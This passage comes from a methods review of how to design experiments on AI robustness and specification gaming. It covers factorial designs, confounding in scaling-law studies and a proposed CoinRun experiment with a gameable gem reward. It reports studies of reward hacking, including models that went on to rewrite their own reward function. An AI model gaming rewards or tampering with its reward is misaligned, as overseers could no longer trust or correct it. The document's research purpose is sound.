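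| What causes the failures | Small, narrow | Large, narrow | Small, broad | Large, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Breadth alone | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Size and breadth together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

All three rows fit the two results equally well, and testing the same two systems again wouldn't show which one is right. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a similar example from chemistry. Two runs use 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst, and two use 200 degrees with 1.5%. The difference in yield could come from the temperature, the catalyst or both, however many times the chemist repeats the runs.

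The last row of the table shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one property depends on another. Its size is the difference between two differences:

interaction = (large, broad − small, broad) − (large, narrow − small, narrow)

This gives (30 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 20 percentage points in the last row and zero in the other two.

Whether model size and task breadth interact can depend on whether the experimenters compare failure rates by ratio or by difference. If a larger model raised the failure rate from 1% to 2% on the narrow task and from 10% to 20% on the broad one, the rate would double on both tasks, so the ratios would show no interaction. The differences would show one, because the rate would rise by one percentage point on the narrow task and ten on the broad one. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

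### Five, sixteen or eight combinations

The simplest design changes one property at a time from a baseline. With two settings for each of the four properties, it needs five combinations. *SimHack* (2026) tests a method for predicting when reward hacking will begin. It changed the model's size, the number of sampled responses, the learning rate and the order of the prompts one at a time, and found that the predictions still worked.

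This design can't detect interactions. In the case shown in the last row of the table, someone who started with the small, narrow system would find that neither a larger model nor a broader task alone made any difference, and would never test the larger model on the broader task, which is the combination that fails.

In the picture-question experiments by Yao and colleagues, the training algorithm that led to the least gaming was GRPO for the 2-billion-parameter model but DAPO for the 8-billion-parameter model. A team that chose its algorithm using the small model could easily have made the wrong choice for the large one.

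Studies that each vary only size can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the rate of reward hacking rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had similar rates, so family seems to matter less than size in that environment. Yao and colleagues found that larger models usually gamed less. The two studies differ in both task and reward, and only an experiment that varies task and reward independently at each model size could show which one reverses the trend.

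A full factorial design tests all 16 combinations of the four properties. It estimates the effect of size by comparing the eight runs with a large model to the eight with a small one, and it reuses the same 16 runs to estimate the effect of each of the other properties. Changing one property at a time would take 40 runs, eight for each of five combinations, to estimate the effects as precisely.

*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* makes the same point about medical trials. One trial of seven components of a depression treatment needed 632 people to detect a small effect of any component. Seven separate trials with the same statistical power would have needed about seven times as many people in total.

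If 16 combinations are too expensive, a half-fraction tests eight of them. The experimenter lists every combination of three properties and uses them to determine the setting of the fourth. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this design in general terms. Applied to the four properties, it gives these runs:

| Run | Model size | Objective | Task | Training set |
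|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Short | Narrow | Small |
| 2 | Large | Short | Narrow | Large |
| 3 | Small | Long | Narrow | Large |
| 4 | Large | Long | Narrow | Small |
| 5 | Small | Short | Broad | Large |
| 6 | Large | Short | Broad | Small |
| 7 | Small | Long | Broad | Small |
| 8 | Large | Long | Broad | Large |

Each property has each setting in four runs, and no two properties always change together. But whenever the model and the task match (small with narrow, or large with broad), the objective and the training set match too (short with small, or long with large). The design therefore can't tell an interaction between size and breadth from one between objective length and training-set size. It has the following blind spots:

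- It can't separate size × objective length from breadth × training-set size.
- It can't separate size × breadth from objective length × training-set size.
- It can't separate size × training-set size from objective length × breadth.
- It can't separate the effect of any one property from the interaction of the other three.
- It can't measure the interaction of all four at all, as Maghsoodloo points out in a textbook chapter on these designs.

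Engineers often accept these limits because interactions among three or more factors tend to be small. In AI robustness, even interactions between two factors can be large. Half a million extra images, for example, clearly helped an image classifier resist attack when it was trained adversarially, but gave it no resistance when it was trained in the ordinary way. The law of robustness also predicts that model size and training-set size interact, and a half-fraction would mix that interaction with another effect.

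NIST describes a compromise that uses 12 runs. After the first eight, the experimenter repeats the four small-model runs with a large model and the other settings unchanged. This separates all the two-property interactions from one another. However, the estimates are less precise than 12 runs would normally give, and the experimenter has to repeat some runs to measure random variation.

### When changing one property changes another

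Some of the properties are hard to vary independently because training ties them together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the computation needed to train a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to calculate the output and four to work out how to adjust the model. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, but a model with 1 billion parameters on only 1 billion tokens. Comparing models at equal computation therefore changes the data, while comparing them at equal data changes the computation.

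The number of examples is also tied to the number of training steps and to how often each example appears. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on a random 20% of the usual data and kept the other settings fixed. Reward rose faster on the training data, but performance on new data was worse. By any given step, each example had appeared about five times as often, so the cause could be the smaller training set or the extra repetition.

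*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gaming was also more apparent when the reward model had learned from less data. Each reward model made five passes over its data, so a smaller training set also meant fewer training steps. An experiment can't change the number of examples while keeping both steps and repetitions fixed, so a good one would fix each in turn. Gao and colleagues did this in part by repeating a small set of comparisons.

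In reinforcement learning, an experimenter can vary the amount of experience separately from the number of updates to the agent's parameters by storing experience and reusing it. For example, an agent with a quarter of the experience could learn from each step four times as often, so that it receives the same number of updates. The separation isn't perfect, because stored experience comes from older versions of the agent, which behaved differently.

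Broadening a task often requires a new objective, since collecting coins in one game and winning races in another are different goals. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing several games that all involve reaching the same kind of object. The experimenter still has to choose whether to fix the total amount of training, which gives an agent with four games a quarter as much practice at each as an agent with one game, or to fix the practice per game, which quadruples the total.

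Adding a term to an objective usually changes which behaviour scores best, so it is hard to vary an objective's length separately from its content. An experiment can avoid this by adding potential-based terms, which make the formula longer without changing the best policy.

### What language-model scaling studies did about it

Researchers who wanted to predict the performance of language models have already varied size and data separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss on new text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, and fitted it with

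L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants. The table applies their fitted values to four combinations.

| | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| 1 billion parameters | 3.48 | 2.42 |

A hundred times more data lowers the loss by 0.35 for the small model and by about 1.1 for the large one. Someone who changed one property at a time from the top-left cell would add the improvement from more data to the improvement from a larger model and predict a loss of 3.13 in the bottom-right cell, instead of 2.42.

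*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used more than 400 trained models and disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use extra computation. With ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase each by a factor of about 3.2.

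Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to a confounded comparison. Designers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all models, so a model that had seen only part of the data still had a high learning rate, and its loss was worse than if the schedule had ended at that point. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also tested larger models, which may explain some of the difference.

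Hoffmann and colleagues used two experimental designs. In one, they chose a range of model sizes and trained each for four lengths spanning a factor of 16. In the other, they fixed nine amounts of computation and varied the model's size within each, so a larger model got fewer tokens. The loss fell and then rose as models grew. They fitted the results of both designs with A/N^α + B/D^β + E, the form that Bartoldson and colleagues later used for image classifiers under attack. The terms for size (N) and data (D) add, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every size. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the effect of extra data depends on model size. One likely reason for the difference is that D means different things in the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues trained on limited sets of text until the loss on new text stopped improving, which can mean repeating the text many times.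 Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they used, so more data also meant more training steps.

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens with about as much computation. The comparison shows which combination of size and data worked better for that amount of computation, but not how much each contributed, because both changed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, cites later work that found that the quality of the text matters too, with higher-quality data calling for fewer tokens per parameter.

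Neither study measured robustness. But researchers could train the same grid of sizes and token counts and then attack every model in it.

### Allowing for accuracy, attackers and computation

A more accurate model can look more robust just because it had more correct answers before the attack. Suppose a large model is right on 90% of inputs before an attack and 72% after it, while a small model goes from 80% to 64%. The large model scores eight percentage points higher under attack, but both models lost a fifth of their correct answers.

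Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the large model's correct answers probably include harder inputs. Experimenters can also compare the models on inputs that both got right. Or they can stop training the large model once it reaches 80%, but then the models also differ in how much they were trained.

Experimenters should also control for the attacker's effort. Each try takes more computation against a larger model, so they should report results both for an equal number of tries and for equal computation. They should adapt the attack to each model separately, because an attack developed against a small model may fail on a large one even where a new attack could succeed.

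Studies should compare model sizes both with equal amounts of training data and with equal amounts of computation, because the size that performs best can differ between the two comparisons.

### An experiment in generated games

Companies keep the training recipes of leading models secret, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of optimising a reward. Partly for this reason, Çağatan and Zhao trained small, openly available models. An experiment on all four properties could go further and train small networks from scratch in games with generated levels, such as CoinRun.

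In every level, the agent should reach a coin before time runs out. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level. The coin's location varies, so agents can't succeed by always going to the same spot. Levels also contain gems, which reappear after the agent collects them. The gems are worth nothing in the correct version of the reward, but 1 point each in the flawed version, where an agent can earn more by collecting gems until time runs out than by reaching the coin.

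| Property | First setting | Second setting | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | A standard network | The same design with about 16 times as many parameters | Levels, experience and number of updates |
| Objective length | Points for the coin, plus gems in the flawed version | The same, plus three potential-based terms | The ranking of policies |
| Task breadth | One platform game | The same game and three others with the same controls and goal | Practice at the platform game |
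| Training-set size | 25 million steps per game | 100 million steps per game | Number of distinct levels and number of updates |

The three extra terms could reward closeness to the coin, distance from monsters and height above the ground. If the designer handles discounting and the end of the level correctly, the terms change every policy's total score from a given starting point by the same amount. The shorter and longer rewards would then rank policies identically, so any difference in gaming would come from how the longer reward affects learning.

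Researchers would train five agents for each of the 16 combinations with each version of the reward, or 160 agents. They would test all of them on new levels of the platform game, using three measures:

- **Adversarial robustness.** An opponent may move up to three obstacles in a level and gets 200 tries. A program checks that the level is still solvable. The measure is the share of previously solved levels that the agent now fails.
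- **Robustness to distribution shift.** The researchers change the background art and make the levels longer, without looking for changes that cause errors. The measure is again the share of previously solved levels that the agent fails, after matching each changed level to an original.
- **Specification gaming.** This uses agents trained on the flawed reward. The measure is the share of levels in which an agent earns more than 10 points from gems and never reaches the coin. An agent that dies early or wanders around doesn't count as gaming.

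The first two measures use agents trained on the correct reward. Before starting, the researchers should decide how large a difference would matter, such as five percentage points.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Small models are harder to fool | Small networks' failure rate under attack is less than five points below large networks' |
| Short objectives are easier to game | Gaming is less than five points more common with the short flawed reward |
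| Narrow systems cope better with new conditions | Agents trained on one game fail fewer shifted levels by less than five points |
| A larger training set makes a system more robust | Four times the experience lowers neither attack failures nor shift failures by five points |

A claim would count as refuted only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below the five-point difference. An interval that included five points would leave the question open. A claim could also fail as a general rule if two properties interacted. For example, small networks might be 15 points harder to fool than large ones after narrow training but five points easier after broad training.

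Suppose the failure rates of agents trained with identical settings have a standard deviation of eight points. Each main effect compares 40 agents with 40 others, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. The interval for an interaction between two properties would be about ±7 points, so the experiment would detect only fairly large interactions.

Testing each agent on thousands of levels wouldn't remove the variation between training runs. A similar problem limits *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), which ran a two-by-two factorial experiment on each of eight language models. Each model made 45 attempts under each condition, but these were five attempts at each of the same nine problems. Baseline gaming ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, so the researchers treat any generalisation to other problems as suggestive. They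 also excluded six models that rarely gamed at baseline, so the results may not apply to such models.

Two extra sets of runs would help separate properties that otherwise vary together. In one, the small networks would receive about 16 times as many updates, to match the computation used by the large networks. In the other, agents trained on four games would get the same total practice as agents trained on one.

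### Would the results apply to real systems?

A careful experiment in small games can show what causes a failure there, but large language models in ordinary use might behave differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this kind of problem affects safety research by reviewing 19 studies of properties that might lead people to lose control of AI systems, including reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation.

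Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing (construct validity), whether it covered all the important parts (content validity), and whether its results would apply elsewhere (external validity). They graded each of these "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. No study received "reasonable" for external validity.

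Uuk and colleagues judged reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two studies. They use the term to mean that evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the risk is improbable. In one of the studies, models that had learned to game easy tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function in fewer than 1% of attempts in new environments, but further training against gaming did not eliminate this behaviour. They gave goal misgeneralisation the same rating based on a single study, whose results might reflect inconsistent behaviour instead of a wrong goal.

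The ratings also have limits. Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results, and considered only models released up to mid-2025. None of the three grades directly measures internal validity, which is whether the experiment shows that one change caused another, so a study could receive good ratings and still confound size with training data. By contrast, the proposed games would control the causes well but have limited external validity.

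### What the existing studies controlled

None of the main controlled studies varied all four properties independently. The last column of the table lists the properties or conditions that changed together in each study, so their effects can't be separated.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Left confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, Pythia models | Model size | Task, labelled examples, earlier training text | Size and training computation |
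| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Model size | Requests, attacks, number of tries | Size and amount of earlier training text |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Number of labelled images | Image collection, limit on the attack | Data, training settings and sometimes network size |
| Souly and colleagues, extra runs | Amount of clean text | Model size | Clean text and training steps |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Source and number of images | Model design | Source and everything else that differs between collections |
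| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | Number of distinct levels | Game, reward, total steps | Number of levels and practice at each |
| Langosco and colleagues | Share of levels with a moved coin | Game, reward, total levels | Share and number of informative levels |
| Zech and colleagues | How strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia | Task, network design, number of patients | Strength of the link and number of cases from each hospital |
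| Tseng and colleagues | Defence | Game, objective | Defence and amount of training |
| Mao and colleagues | Additional task | Shared network, photographs | Additional task and its weight in training |
| Popov and colleagues | Length of the reward | Robot, task | Length and guidance towards the goal |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward-model size, comparisons and policy size, separately | Gold reward model | Comparisons and training steps, except in one check |
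| Liu and colleagues | Reward model | Test pairs | Size, family, design and training data |
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | Environment, flawed reward | Width and depth |
| Yao and colleagues | Size, reward, ambiguity, algorithm | Model family | Ambiguity in training and in testing |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Model size | Games, visible reward | Size and earlier training |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Later training | Number of parameters | Training method, content and amount |
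| Roth and colleagues | Task difficulty | Models, planted exploits | Difficulty and length in two of three games |
| Zhao and colleagues, SpecBench | Program length | Number of visible tests, approximately | Length, test coverage and programming language |
| Hägele and colleagues, optimiser task | Model size | Task, data, objective | Size and training computation |
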